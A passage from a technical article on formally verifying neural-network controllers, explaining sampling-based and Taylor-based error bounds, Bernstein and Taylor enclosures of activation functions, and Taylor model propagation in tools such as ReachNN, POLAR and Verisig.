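This bound is trivial to compute once L is known, but it is very loose. With L = 10, two inputs, a box 0.1 wide and degree 3 in each variable, the bound is 0.41. Approximating the network by its value at the centre of the box would give an error of at most 0.71. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require degree 500,000 in each variable.

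In the scalar loop, the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial of tanh is off by at most 0.0011 on the hull [0.208264, 0.331530], but the formula gives a bound of 0.059, which is more than fifty times too large. Tanh is almost straight on this interval, but the formula uses only a Lipschitz constant, which limits the function's steepness and does not measure its curvature.

### A bound from samples

The alternative is to measure the error at many points and use L only for the short distances between them. Huang and colleagues divide the box into a grid of p₁ × … × pₘ cells and evaluate both the network and the polynomial P at the centre c of each cell. For any other point x in the cell, the triangle inequality gives

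|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |P(x) − P(c)| + |P(c) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − κ(x)|.

The middle term is the measured error. The last is at most L times the distance from x to c, which is at most half the cell's diagonal. If P has the Lipschitz constant L as well, the same holds for the remaining term, and the two halves add up to one full diagonal. Over the whole box, the error is then at most

ε = max over all cells of |P(c) − κ(c)| + L · √(Σⱼ ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)²).

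The bound converges to the exact maximum error as the grid becomes finer. The exact maximum lies between the largest error at the centres and the bound, and these two values differ only by the diagonal term, which shrinks to zero.

Users choose how large the diagonal term may be, a tolerance δ that Huang and colleagues call the sampling error precision. The grid then needs

pⱼ = L · (uⱼ − lⱼ) · √m / δ, rounded up,

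cells along variable j. Each cell side is then at most δ/(L√m), so the diagonal is at most δ/L.

In ReachNN's experiments this term often makes up nearly the whole bound, so the polynomials fit the controllers more closely than the certified errors suggest. For the ReLU controller on plant 1, the precision was 0.001 and the certified error was 0.0009995. For plant 5, whose controllers have 100 neurons per layer, a precision of 0.004 gave certified errors between 0.0038 and 0.0040 for the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh controllers.

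Huang and colleagues measured the actual fitting error for plant 2 by dense sampling on a box 0.2 wide in both variables. It was around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh controllers and around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU controller, which is presumably linear on that box up to rounding. Their certified errors for the same controllers are 0.020, 0.019 and 0.009. The certified errors may belong to a different control step, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that they overestimate the actual error by a factor of a hundred or more.

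### The number of samples

The number of grid samples grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table assumes L = 10, a box 0.1 wide in every variable, and a precision of 0.001. Its last column also assumes a processor that handles a billion samples per second.

| Network inputs | Cells per variable | Cells in total | Time per control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,415 | 2.0 million | 0.002 seconds |
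| 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4.4 hours |
| 6 | 2,450 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | about 6,900 years |

With four inputs, building a degree-3 polynomial takes 256 network evaluations, while certifying it takes 16 trillion. Splitting the box into smaller boxes does not reduce the second number unless L is smaller on the pieces, because the cell size depends only on L, δ and the number of inputs, and the cells still have to fill the same volume.

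Making the precision δ coarser or L smaller by some factor divides the cell count by the m-th power of that factor. With four inputs, using δ = 0.01 instead of 0.001 reduces the count by a factor of 10,000. Huang and colleagues computed L = 874.5 for a four-input controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, and the error bound became too large at the tenth control step. They then trained a replacement network with L = 14.7, which needs about 12 million times fewer cells at equal precision and box size.

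Every cell requires the same calculation on different numbers, so ReachNN\* runs the sampling faster on a graphics processor. Huang and colleagues reported speed-ups between 7 and 422 times, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In the same running time, a 422-fold speed-up allows the ratio L·(u − l)/δ to grow only by a factor of 20 for two inputs, 4.5 for four and 2.7 for six. On plant 6, which has four state variables, two runs still took 1,126 and 1,410 seconds.

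*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), an outside comparison of ReachNN\* with the competing tool BBReach, reports less favourable results. ReachNN\* failed to verify 15 of 28 instances because the enclosure was too loose or the computation did not finish. The test ran ReachNN\* on 32 CPU cores, so the times are weak evidence of how fast the GPU version would run, but a faster processor would not by itself tighten the enclosures.

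### A gap in the proof

The sampling bound assumes that the polynomial P has the same Lipschitz constant L as the network. In one variable this is true. The derivative of a Bernstein polynomial of degree d on [0, 1] is

B′(z) = Σ d · [κ((k+1)/d) − κ(k/d)] · C(d−1, k) · z^k · (1 − z)^(d−1−k),

where k runs from 0 to d − 1. The factor d·[κ((k+1)/d) − κ(k/d)] is the slope of κ between two neighbouring grid points, so its size is at most L. The remaining factors are again coin-toss probabilities that sum to one. B′(z) is thus an average of slopes no steeper than L. Brown, Elliott and Paget gave an elementary proof of the result in 1987, according to *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (2016), and ReachNN's proof cites theirs for any number of variables.

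With two variables and Euclidean distance, the claim is false. Let f(x) = |x| be the distance from the origin on the unit square, which has the Lipschitz constant 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) uses the corner values 0, 1, 1 and √2:

B(x) = x₁ + x₂ − (2 − √2)·x₁x₂.

The gradient of B at the origin is (1, 1), which has length √2, so B rises there along the diagonal about 1.41 times as fast as f can.

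The error bound still holds for |x|, because B − f always changes by less than 2 per unit of distance, which is all the bound requires. For other functions, the inequality for a single cell can fail. For example, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can equal 0 at the origin, 1 at the other three corners, 0.1556 at (0.11, 0.11) and 0.1414 at (0.12, 0.12), since no two of these values differ by more than the distance between their points. Its Bernstein polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with an error of 0.0523 at (0.11, 0.11) and 0.0842 at (0.12, 0.12). In a cell 0.02 wide centred at (0.11, 0.11), the inequality allows an error of at most 0.0523 + 0.0283 = 0.0806, which the error at the corner (0.12, 0.12) exceeds.

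The bound for the whole box uses the largest error at any cell centre. In this example, the centre of the next cell along the diagonal, (0.13, 0.13), has an error of at least 0.0875, so the whole-box bound still holds. But the published proof does not show that another cell's centre will always have a large enough error.

The repair is simple. The one-variable argument applies to each variable separately, so every partial derivative of P is at most L in size, and the gradient has length at most √m·L. Put differently, P keeps the constant L if distances are measured by adding up the changes in all coordinates (the ℓ₁ distance). *A generalization of Kantorovich operators for convex compact subsets* (2016) gives the condition for preserving Lipschitz constants on the hypercube in this form. The sound version of the bound is

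ε = max over all cells of |P(c) − κ(c)| + ((1 + √m)/2) · L · (cell diagonal).

The extra factor is 1.21 for two inputs, 1.5 for four and 1.72 for six, so keeping the precision at δ requires 1.5, 5 and 26 times as many grid cells, respectively. An implementation can often avoid most of this increase by bounding the slope of P directly. The largest difference between neighbouring grid values, divided by their spacing, bounds each partial derivative of P. This bound needs no new evaluations of the network and can be far below a constant L obtained by multiplying bounds for the layers.

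ReachNN's published verdicts are probably still correct, since its L usually overestimates the true constant by more than the missing factor. But this depends on the network, so a formal proof cannot rely on it.

The bound that needs no samples is unaffected, because its derivation never uses the slope of P.

### Bounding derivatives instead of sampling

Networks with smooth activation functions offer a way around the grid. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, expand the whole network around a centre point x₀. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule in code, gives the exact gradient g and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. For a displacement s from the centre and one output of the network,

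|κ(x₀ + s) − κ(x₀) − g·s − ½ sᵀHs| ≤ (M/6)·‖s‖³,

where M is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. The proof restricts the network to the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + s. The second derivative along this line moves away from its starting value at a rate of at most M‖s‖³, and integrating twice produces the factor 1/6.

This is again a polynomial plus a certified remainder, but its remainder shrinks with the cube of the box size and it requires one evaluation point. On the hull from the scalar loop, whose half-width is 0.0616, the derivative constants of tanh over the whole real line are enough to compare the orders:

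| Expansion around the centre | What the remainder uses | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Value only | steepest slope, 1 | ±0.0616 |
| Value and slope | largest second derivative, 0.770 | ±0.00146 |
| Value, slope and curvature | largest third derivative, 2 | ±0.000078 |

A higher-order bound is not always tighter. Entesari and Fazlyab compare upper bounds on a network's output over a ball of radius r. The bound that uses the gradient g at the centre is at least as tight as the one that uses only the network's Lipschitz constant L when r ≤ 2(L − ‖g‖)/L₁, where L₁ is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The bound that also uses the Hessian is at least as tight as the gradient bound when r ≤ 3(L₁ − λ)/M, where M is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian and λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the centre, or zero if that is negative. Computing the Hessian bound already requires the quantities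 used in the other two, so their method, HiTaB, computes all three and keeps the smallest.

The difficult part is M. HiTaB computes it with a recursion through the layers. For neuron j of a layer, let wⱼ be its row of weights, A and A₁ Lipschitz constants for the previous layer's outputs and for their derivative, and Aᵢ and Mᵢ the constants for the gradient and Hessian of output i of that layer. With σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ for the largest first, second and third derivatives of the activation function, the new constant is

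Mⱼ = σ₃‖wⱼ‖³A³ + 2σ₂‖wⱼ‖²A₁A + Σᵢ (σ₂‖wⱼ‖·|wⱼᵢ|·A·Aᵢ + σ₁·|wⱼᵢ|·Mᵢ).

Loose layer constants are a bigger problem here, because if A is twice too large, the leading term is eight times too large. The cube of a small radius can offset this, so HiTaB also divides the input box into smaller boxes until the bounds are within a given tolerance. This procedure, called branch and bound, refines only the boxes that can still affect the maximum.

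Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTaB on a quadrotor with six state variables. Its controller is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, trained to imitate an optimisation-based controller that steers around two spherical obstacles. They computed reachable sets for ten steps (one second in total) and compared HiTaB with an earlier method that uses only the gradient. The table gives averages over ten runs.

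| Tolerance | Method | Boxes examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | gradient only | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | gradient only | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 s |

Using the Hessian reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 7.6 at the coarser tolerance and 3.7 at the finer one. At the finer tolerance it saves almost no time, and the 24-second difference is within the variation between runs. This is because each box takes about 3.5 times as long when the algorithm also computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. These experiments ran on a CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a GPU to speed up the algorithm.

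Tightening the tolerance tenfold multiplied the number of boxes HiTaB used by 3.6, whereas ReachNN's grid rule would multiply the number of cells by a million for six inputs. The comparison is not quite fair, because ReachNN must bound the error over the entire box, while HiTaB only searches for the maximum of the next state in a few chosen directions.

The experiment also uses an easier control loop than ReachNN's benchmarks. The quadrotor's equations are linear and in discrete time, so the next state's component in any direction is a linear function of the state plus a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and HiTaB can bound the combination directly. This preserves the link between state and control input within a step, but enclosing the states in a rotated rectangle between steps loses the dependence on the initial state. For a nonlinear plant, the flowpipe computation would need the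 polynomial and its cubic remainder as a Taylor model, which Entesari and Fazlyab did not try. Their derivation also requires an activation function with a Lipschitz second derivative, which rules out ReLU and the mixed ReLU and tanh controllers that ReachNN can handle.

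## Enclosing a single activation function

A grid over the whole state box becomes too large to compute beyond a few state variables. Inside the network, the only nonlinear operations are the activation functions, and each takes a single number as input. Methods that work through the network layer by layer therefore solve only one-variable problems. Given an interval [a, b] that contains every value z a neuron can receive, they find a polynomial p and an interval I such that σ(z) ∈ p(z) + I for every z in [a, b].

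A neuron's input interval comes from the Taylor model of its weighted input. In an example from *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), the measurement is y = 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁ + [−0.01, 0.01], where x₁ lies in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic puts y in [−0.03, 0.884], so a sigmoid neuron that receives 0.2y + 0.1 has the input interval [0.094, 0.2768].

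### Taylor expansions of the sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid S and the hyperbolic tangent T satisfy

S′ = S(1 − S) and T′ = 1 − T².

Every higher derivative is therefore a polynomial in the function's own value. If Qₙ(T) is the n-th derivative of tanh, the chain rule gives Qₙ₊₁(T) = Qₙ′(T)·(1 − T²):

- T′ = 1 − T²
- T″ = −2T + 2T³
- T‴ = −2 + 8T² − 6T⁴
- T⁗ = 16T − 40T³ + 24T⁵
- the fifth derivative is 16 − 136T² + 240T⁴ − 120T⁶.

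One evaluation of tanh thus yields all its derivatives at that point. The same is true of the sigmoid S, whose first derivative is S(1 − S). Ivanov and colleagues note that the sigmoid's coefficients correspond to the Eulerian numbers, which are whole numbers from combinatorics, so a tool can look them up in a table.

The first version of Ivanov and colleagues' tool, Verisig, used the identity S′ = S(1 − S) to treat each neuron as a differential equation. The function g(t) = S(tz) equals 0.5 at t = 0 and S(z) at t = 1, and satisfies g′ = z·g·(1 − g). A flowpipe tool can therefore compute a neuron's output by integrating this equation over one unit of artificial time, but must do so for every neuron. They later replaced the integration with a Taylor expansion and report that the method then scaled about ten times better with no loss of precision.

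The expansion of order k uses the centre c of the interval:

p(z) = σ(c) + σ′(c)(z − c) + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)(z − c)ᵏ/k!.

By Lagrange's formula the error at z is σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)·(z − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k+1)! for some ξ between c and z. Let r be the half-width of the interval and D an interval that contains all values of the (k+1)-st derivative on [a, b]. Then the remainder is

I = D · [−r, r]ᵏ⁺¹ / (k+1)!.

Computing D by plain interval arithmetic brings back the dependency problem, because T occurs several times in each formula. On [−0.5, 0.5], where T ranges over ±0.462, adding the ranges of the three terms of T⁗ gives ±11.8, but the true range is ±4.09. A better way is to compare the derivative's values at its local maxima and minima and at the ends of the interval. For T⁗, these local maxima and minima satisfy 16 − 120T² + 120T⁴ = 0, a quadratic in T² with solutions 0.158 and 0.842. Ivanov and colleagues find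 the optima analytically for derivatives up to the fourth and use conservative numerical bounds for higher derivatives.

For their sigmoid neuron, the centre is 0.1854, the half-width is 0.0914, and the second-order expansion is

0.5462 + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

The third derivative lies between −0.1239 and −0.1157 on the interval, so the error is at most 0.1239 · 0.0914³/6, or about 1.6·10⁻⁵, in magnitude. Ivanov and colleagues give remainder bounds of −1.54·10⁻⁵ and −1.47·10⁻⁵ for this example. These cannot be right, because the error is zero at the centre and positive to the left of it. They appear to have evaluated the formula only at the right end of the interval. This mistake is harmless in an illustration, but an implementation that copied it would no longer be guaranteed to enclose the activation function.

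### Interval width and order

The table gives the remainder for tanh on four intervals centred at zero, computed from Lagrange's formula with the exact maximum of the derivative. Each entry e stands for the interval [−e, e]. The last column gives the actual largest error of a Bernstein polynomial of order 3.

| Interval | Taylor, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Bernstein, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
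| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.00099 | 0.00033 | 0.0000065 | 0.0000013 | 0.000099 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.011 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.170 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| [−2, 2] | 1.54 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 4.27 | 0.213 |

On the narrowest interval each extra order pays, and order 4 is about 750 times more accurate than order 1.

On [−2, 2] the remainder grows with the order. Since tanh stays within ±0.964 on this interval, the constant polynomial 0 with a remainder of ±0.964 would be tighter than any of the four expansions. The remainder grows because the Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for |z| < π/2, about 1.57, as tanh has poles at ±iπ/2 in the complex plane. Tighter bounds on the derivatives would not fix this, because the polynomials themselves are far from tanh. At z = 2 the Taylor polynomials of orders 1, 3 and 5 have the values 2, −0.67 and 3.6, while tanh(2)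 is 0.964. Around another centre c the radius of convergence is √(c² + π²/4), so the intervals can be somewhat wider for saturated neurons.

The sigmoid is a scaled and shifted tanh, S(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2), so its remainder on [−2r, 2r] is half of tanh's on [−r, r]. For example, the sigmoid's third-order remainder on [−2, 2] is 0.085. The problems that arise for tanh on a given interval arise for the sigmoid on one twice as wide.

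### Bernstein polynomials in one variable

A Taylor polynomial uses only the function's behaviour at one point. A Bernstein polynomial uses values from across the interval:

p(z) = Σ σ(a + s(b − a)/k) · C(k, s) · wˢ(1 − w)ᵏ⁻ˢ, with w = (z − a)/(b − a),

where s runs from 0 to k. It needs k + 1 evaluations of the activation function, however many state variables the plant has, and like the multivariate version it also covers ReLU.

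In POLAR, Huang and colleagues use the one-variable form of ReachNN's sampling bound. With m equal cells and their midpoints c₁, …, cₘ, it reads

ε = max over s of |p(cₛ) − σ(cₛ)| + L·(b − a)/m,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of σ on [a, b]. The flaw in ReachNN's proof does not arise here, because in one variable a Bernstein polynomial really does inherit the function's Lipschitz constant. The sampling is also cheap. For tanh on [−2, 2], 4,000 cells reduce the last term to 0.001, whereas the same precision for a whole network with four inputs took 16 trillion cells in the earlier example.

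*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies the technique to arbitrary quadratic approximations, not only Bernstein polynomials. The slope of a quadratic on an interval lies between its slopes at the two ends, and the slope of the activation function has the fixed limits given earlier. Subtracting one range from the other bounds how fast the error can change, which determines the sample spacing needed for a chosen precision. The paper uses a precision of 0.001.

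Bernstein polynomials have smaller errors than Taylor expansions of the same order on wide intervals and larger errors on narrow ones. At order 3, the table shows similar errors on [−0.5, 0.5]. On [−2, 2] the Bernstein error is 13 times smaller than the Taylor remainder, and on [−0.1, 0.1] it is 15 times larger. Sampling widens the gap on narrow intervals. With 1,000 cells on [−0.1, 0.1], the term L(b − a)/m alone is 0.0002, thirty times the whole Taylor remainder. Raising the Bernstein order k helps little, because the error shrinks no faster than 1/k even for smooth functions, as *Iterated Bernstein polynomial approximations* (2009) notes.

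The sampled remainder can be halved for the sigmoid on an interval that does not cross zero. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the sigmoid's second derivative as S(1 − S)(1 − 2S), which is positive for negative inputs and negative for positive ones. On such an interval, the sigmoid therefore curves in only one direction, and its Bernstein polynomial lies on one side of it. The error then fits in [0, ε] or [−ε, 0] instead of [−ε, ε]. Sampling is still needed to find ε.

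### The exact remainder for ReLU

For ReLU, even ε has a formula. If a ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and the enclosure is the polynomial z with remainder zero. If b ≤ 0, the output is always zero. Only an interval with a < 0 < b needs an approximation.

The Bernstein polynomial p of ReLU never falls below ReLU. In the coin-toss reading, p(z) is the average of ReLU(X), where X is a random grid point with mean z. Since ReLU is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least ReLU(z). Bernstein himself wrote his polynomials as such averages, according to *Non-uniform non-asymptotical sharp estimate for the rate of convergence* (2015).

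The gap p − ReLU is largest at zero. The slope of p is an average of the slopes of ReLU between neighbouring grid points, which all lie between 0 and 1, so p′ also lies between 0 and 1 everywhere. To the left of zero, ReLU is flat, so the gap has slope p′ ≥ 0 and never decreases. To the right, ReLU has slope 1, so the gap has slope p′ − 1 ≤ 0 and never increases. The largest gap is therefore p(0) − ReLU(0) = p(0).

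Together the two facts give ReLU(z) ∈ p(z) + [−p(0), 0]. Shifting the polynomial down by half of p(0) centres the remainder:

ReLU(z) ∈ p(z) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

The remainder for this polynomial cannot be narrower, because the gap is zero at both ends of the input interval and p(0) in the middle. A sampled remainder [−ε, ε] would be at least twice as wide, since ε is at least p(0) and the remainder is symmetric about zero.

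On [−1, 1] the first four orders give:

| Order | Bernstein polynomial of ReLU | p(0) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + z)/2 | 0.5 | ±0.25 |
| 2 | (1 + z)²/4 | 0.25 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | (1 + z)²/4 | 0.25 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | (1 + z)³(3 − z)/16 | 0.1875 | ±0.09375 |

Orders 2 and 3 produce the same polynomial on a symmetric interval, so raising the order from 2 to 3 does not tighten the enclosure. The order-2 Taylor model is 0.125 + 0.5z + 0.25z² with remainder [−0.125, 0.125]. It allows outputs down to −0.25 at z = −1, although ReLU is never negative.

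Huang and colleagues first used the exact offset in the version of POLAR they entered in ARCH-COMP 2022, an annual competition for verification tools. Wang and colleagues built it into POLAR's successor, POLAR-Express, and tested it on a ReLU controller for a plant with three state variables. POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds and produced tighter flowpipes than POLAR, which took 7.1 seconds. POLAR-Express can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel, so the offset may not explain the whole speed-up.

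*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses the same offset to bound the outputs of ReLU networks. For positive inputs, its proof relies on ReLU being non-negative. That is not enough, because p also grows there, but the slope argument above completes the proof. On [−6, 10], the paper reports that the area between p and p − p(0) is 37.5 at order 2, 28.1 at order 3 and 16.9 at order 8, compared with 80 for linear relaxations, which enclose ReLU between straight lines.

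The comparison overstates the advantage of the polynomials because tighter linear relaxations exist than the one with area 80, which is the region between the horizontal axis and the chord from (−6, 0) to (10, 10). The band between the chord and the parallel line through the origin, which the Bernstein construction yields at order 1, has an area of 60. The triangle between the chord and ReLU has an area of 30, less than that of the order-2 band. But the triangle does not fit into Taylor model arithmetic because it is not a polynomial plus an interval.

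### How fast the ReLU error can fall

On [−1, 1], p(0) is the average of ReLU(X) for X = 2K/k − 1, where K counts the heads in k tosses of a fair coin. Since ReLU(X) = (X + |X|)/2 and X averages zero, p(0) is half the average of |X|. The standard deviation of X is 1/√k. For large k, X is nearly normally distributed, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

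p(0) ≈ ½ · √(2/π) / √k = 1/√(2πk) ≈ 0.399/√k.

At k = 4, the approximation is already close, giving 0.199 against the exact 0.1875. Halving the remainder requires four times the order, and a remainder of ±0.01 requires order 400. On a wider interval [−r, r], the error and the remainder for a given order grow in proportion to r.

The best polynomials do better than this, although they still converge slowly for a function with a kink. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the best error for ReLU is half that for |z|. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020) recounts Bernstein's result that the smallest possible error for |z| on [−1, 1] behaves like β/k, with β between 0.278 and 0.286. Stahl, in *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]*, gives β = 0.28016. The error for ReLU is therefore about 0.14/k, so a remainder of ±0.01 needs only order 14.

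The difference is smaller at the orders that verification tools use. The best quadratic for ReLU on [−1, 1] is 0.0625 + 0.5z + 0.5z², with a largest error of 0.0625, half that of the Bernstein quadratic. At order 100, the Bernstein error is 14 times the best error. The Bernstein polynomial is less accurate, but its exact remainder on any interval can be found by evaluating the polynomial once at zero. Polynomials that come closer to the best error, such as those from Chebyshev interpolation, need a separate error bound.

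### Why the smaller remainder can lose

For a smooth activation function, a tool can compute both a Taylor and a Bernstein enclosure. The better choice is the one with the smaller remainder after substituting the neuron's input. Huang and colleagues show that this is not always the one with the smaller remainder before substitution, because the input has a remainder of its own.

They state the question as the accuracy preservation problem. Suppose (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂) both enclose f, and I₁ is narrower than I₂. Let (q, J) be a Taylor model whose range lies within the domain of both. Is the remainder of p₁(q + J) + I₁ then narrower than that of p₂(q + J) + I₂, if Taylor model arithmetic of order k computes both? It need not be. Their counterexample has two cubic enclosures of the sigmoid:

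- p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with I₁ = [−0.0000793, 0.000192]
- p₂ = 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with I₂ = [−0.000242, 0.000242].

The input is x ∈ 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1] with y in [−1, 1], and the polynomial p₁ is the Taylor expansion at zero. After substituting this input, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for p₁ and [−0.0253, 0.0253] for p₂, which is little more than half as wide.

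The reversal comes from the coefficients. The linear term turns the input's remainder J = [−0.1, 0.1] into ±0.025 for p₁ and ±0.0249 for p₂. Both are about a hundred times as large as I₁ and I₂, so the quality of the original enclosures hardly matters. The cubic terms multiply J by the range of q, and the cubic coefficient of p₁ is 4.5 times larger than that of p₂. Recomputing the example from the printed coefficients gives only about ±0.026 for p₁ and ±0.025 for p₂. The remainder for p₁ is still larger, so the answer to the accuracy preservation problem is still no, but the recomputation does not reproduce the near doubling.

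Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, make the mechanism visible in a second-order example. For an input Taylor model (q, J) and an expansion around a, with B(q) for the range of q, the output remainder is

σ′(a)·J + ½σ″(a)·(2(B(q) − a)·J + J²) + I.

Only the last term measures how well the polynomial fits the activation function. When J is small, I can dominate, and the polynomial with the better fit then gives the tighter enclosure, but when J is large, the tightness depends mainly on the size of the coefficients.

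POLAR therefore computes both enclosures for each activation function, composes each with the incoming Taylor model, and keeps the one with the narrower remainder. This rule is greedy, since the narrower remainder after one layer could still lead to a wider one after the next.

In experiments on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller, POLAR has to enclose 9,600 neurons over 50 control steps. Starting from an initial set of radius 0.05, with symbolic remainders and order 3 or 4, it never chose a Bernstein polynomial over a Taylor expansion. At radius 0.1 and order 2, it chose Bernstein polynomials for 4.8 per cent of the neurons, which reduced the width of the final remainder from 0.0023 to 0.0011. At radius 0.4, only the version with both symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials completed all 50 steps, and only at order 4, where it used Bernstein polynomials for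 3.25 per cent of the neurons. As in the tanh table, Taylor expansions are better when the input intervals are narrow, but how the few neurons with wide intervals are enclosed can determine whether the computation finishes.

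## Carrying a Taylor model through the layers

Taylor model arithmetic applies a layer's weights and biases exactly to the polynomial part, so a tool that can enclose one activation function can enclose the whole network layer by layer. Ivanov and colleagues did this with Taylor expansions for sigmoid and tanh networks, and Huang and colleagues extended it in POLAR to any continuous activation function.

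### The algorithm line by line

The input is the Taylor model (p, I) of the current state, whose variables describe the initial state x₀. For each layer, with weight matrix W and bias b, the algorithm carries out four steps:

1. **Affine map.** Compute (q, J) = W·(p, I) + b. The polynomials combine exactly. The remainders combine by interval arithmetic, so for symmetric intervals each neuron receives the sum of the incoming remainders, weighted by the absolute values of its weights.
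2. **Activation polynomial.** Bound the range of q + J to find each neuron's input interval, and choose a Taylor or Bernstein polynomial for the activation function on that interval.
3. **Activation remainder.** Bound the error of this polynomial on the same interval.
4. **Composition.** Substitute (q, J) into the activation polynomial, move all terms above order k into the remainder, and add the activation remainder. The result is the input of the next layer.

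After the last layer, the Taylor model expresses the control input as a polynomial in x₀ plus an interval. This enclosure is sound because every step preserves containment at each x₀.

### Two layers of two neurons

The following example uses order 2 and tanh in both layers. The state has two components, and earlier control steps have left an error of 0.01 in each:

x₁ ∈ 0.1s₁ + [−0.01, 0.01] and x₂ ∈ 0.1s₂ + [−0.01, 0.01], with s₁ and s₂ in [−1, 1].

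The first layer computes tanh(0.5 + x₁ − x₂) and tanh(x₁ + x₂). Its affine map gives

z₁ ∈ 0.5 + 0.1s₁ − 0.1s₂ + [−0.02, 0.02]

z₂ ∈ 0.1s₁ + 0.1s₂ + [−0.02, 0.02].

The input intervals are [0.28, 0.72] and [−0.22, 0.22]. Second-order expansions around 0.5 and 0, with remainders from Lagrange's formula, are

tanh(z₁) ∈ 0.462117 + 0.786448(z₁ − 0.5) − 0.363431(z₁ − 0.5)² + [−0.00255, 0.00255]

tanh(z₂) ∈ z₂ + [−0.00355, 0.00355].

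For the composition, write z₁ − 0.5 as r + J, where r = 0.1(s₁ − s₂) ranges over [−0.2, 0.2] and J = [−0.02, 0.02]. The linear term turns J into ±0.01573. The square is r² + 2rJ + J², and the last two terms lie within ±0.0084, which the coefficient reduces to ±0.00305. Adding the activation remainder gives a total of 0.02133. The second neuron has no quadratic term, so its remainder is 0.02 + 0.00355. The outputs of the first layer are

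y₁ ∈ 0.462117 + 0.078645(s₁ − s₂) − 0.003634(s₁ − s₂)² + [−0.02133, 0.02133]

y₂ ∈ 0.1(s₁ + s₂) + [−0.02355, 0.02355].

The second layer computes u₁ = tanh(y₁ + y₂) and u₂ = tanh(−y₁ + y₂). The two neurons mirror each other and end up with equal remainders, so it is enough to follow u₁. Its input is

y₁ + y₂ ∈ 0.462117 + 0.178645s₁ + 0.021355s₂ − 0.003634(s₁ − s₂)² + [−0.04488, 0.04488].

The expansion of tanh around 0.462117 has the coefficients 0.431808, 0.813542 and −0.351294. Squaring the input now produces terms of degree 3 and 4 in s₁ and s₂, which the arithmetic truncates and adds to the remainder. The result is

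u₁ ∈ 0.431808 + 0.145335s₁ + 0.017373s₂ + (quadratic terms) + [−0.05102, 0.05102].

Error enters the remainder from four sources:

| Source of the remainder | First layer, y₁ | Second layer, u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming remainder times the slope | 0.01573 | 0.03651 |
| Incoming remainder in the quadratic term | 0.00305 | 0.00747 |
| Truncated terms | 0 | 0.00212 |
| Error of the activation polynomial | 0.00255 | 0.00492 |
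| Total | 0.02133 | 0.05102 |

The remainder is a tenth as large as the linear part at the input and almost a third as large at the output. Most of the output remainder is earlier error that the affine maps have amplified, and the activation polynomials add little.

The four sources also reinforce each other. A wider remainder widens the neuron's input interval, and the Lagrange remainder of a second-order expansion grows with the cube of that interval's width. If the state set and its error are both four times as wide, at 0.4s ± 0.04, the same calculation gives u₁ a remainder of ±2.87. This is 56 times as large as before and wider than tanh's range of [−1, 1].

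Huang and colleagues report that on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the remainders of the controller's outputs in Verisig 2.0 reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth control step. The controller's last hidden layer is sigmoid, so its neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 1, and plain interval arithmetic would have given a far smaller bound.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Verisig 2.0 already contained two remedies, which Ivanov and colleagues adapted from reachability analysis for differential equations. They attribute much of the remainder's growth to the interval bound on the polynomial part, which multiplies the incoming remainder in the quadratic term. An axis-aligned box around a slanted set contains a lot of empty space. For example, the points (s₁ + 0.1s₂, s₁ − 0.1s₂) form a thin diagonal strip of area 0.8, but the box around it has area 4.84.

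Preconditioning rotates the coordinates to fit the set. The algorithm scales the variables to [−1, 1] and splits the layer's input into a constant c, linear terms Ms, higher-order terms N and the remainder I. It then factors M into QR, where Q is orthonormal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. For the strip, R is diagonal with entries 1.414 and 0.1414, so in the rotated coordinates the strip is an axis-aligned rectangle. The input becomes a composition of two Taylor models:

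- c + Qv, which has no remainder
- v ∈ Rs + QᵀN + QᵀI.

The tool expands the activation functions on the model without a remainder and then substitutes v. It repeats the factorisation in every layer. If it kept the result as a chain of models instead, most of the variation would stay in the model for v, and the factorisation would help little in later layers.

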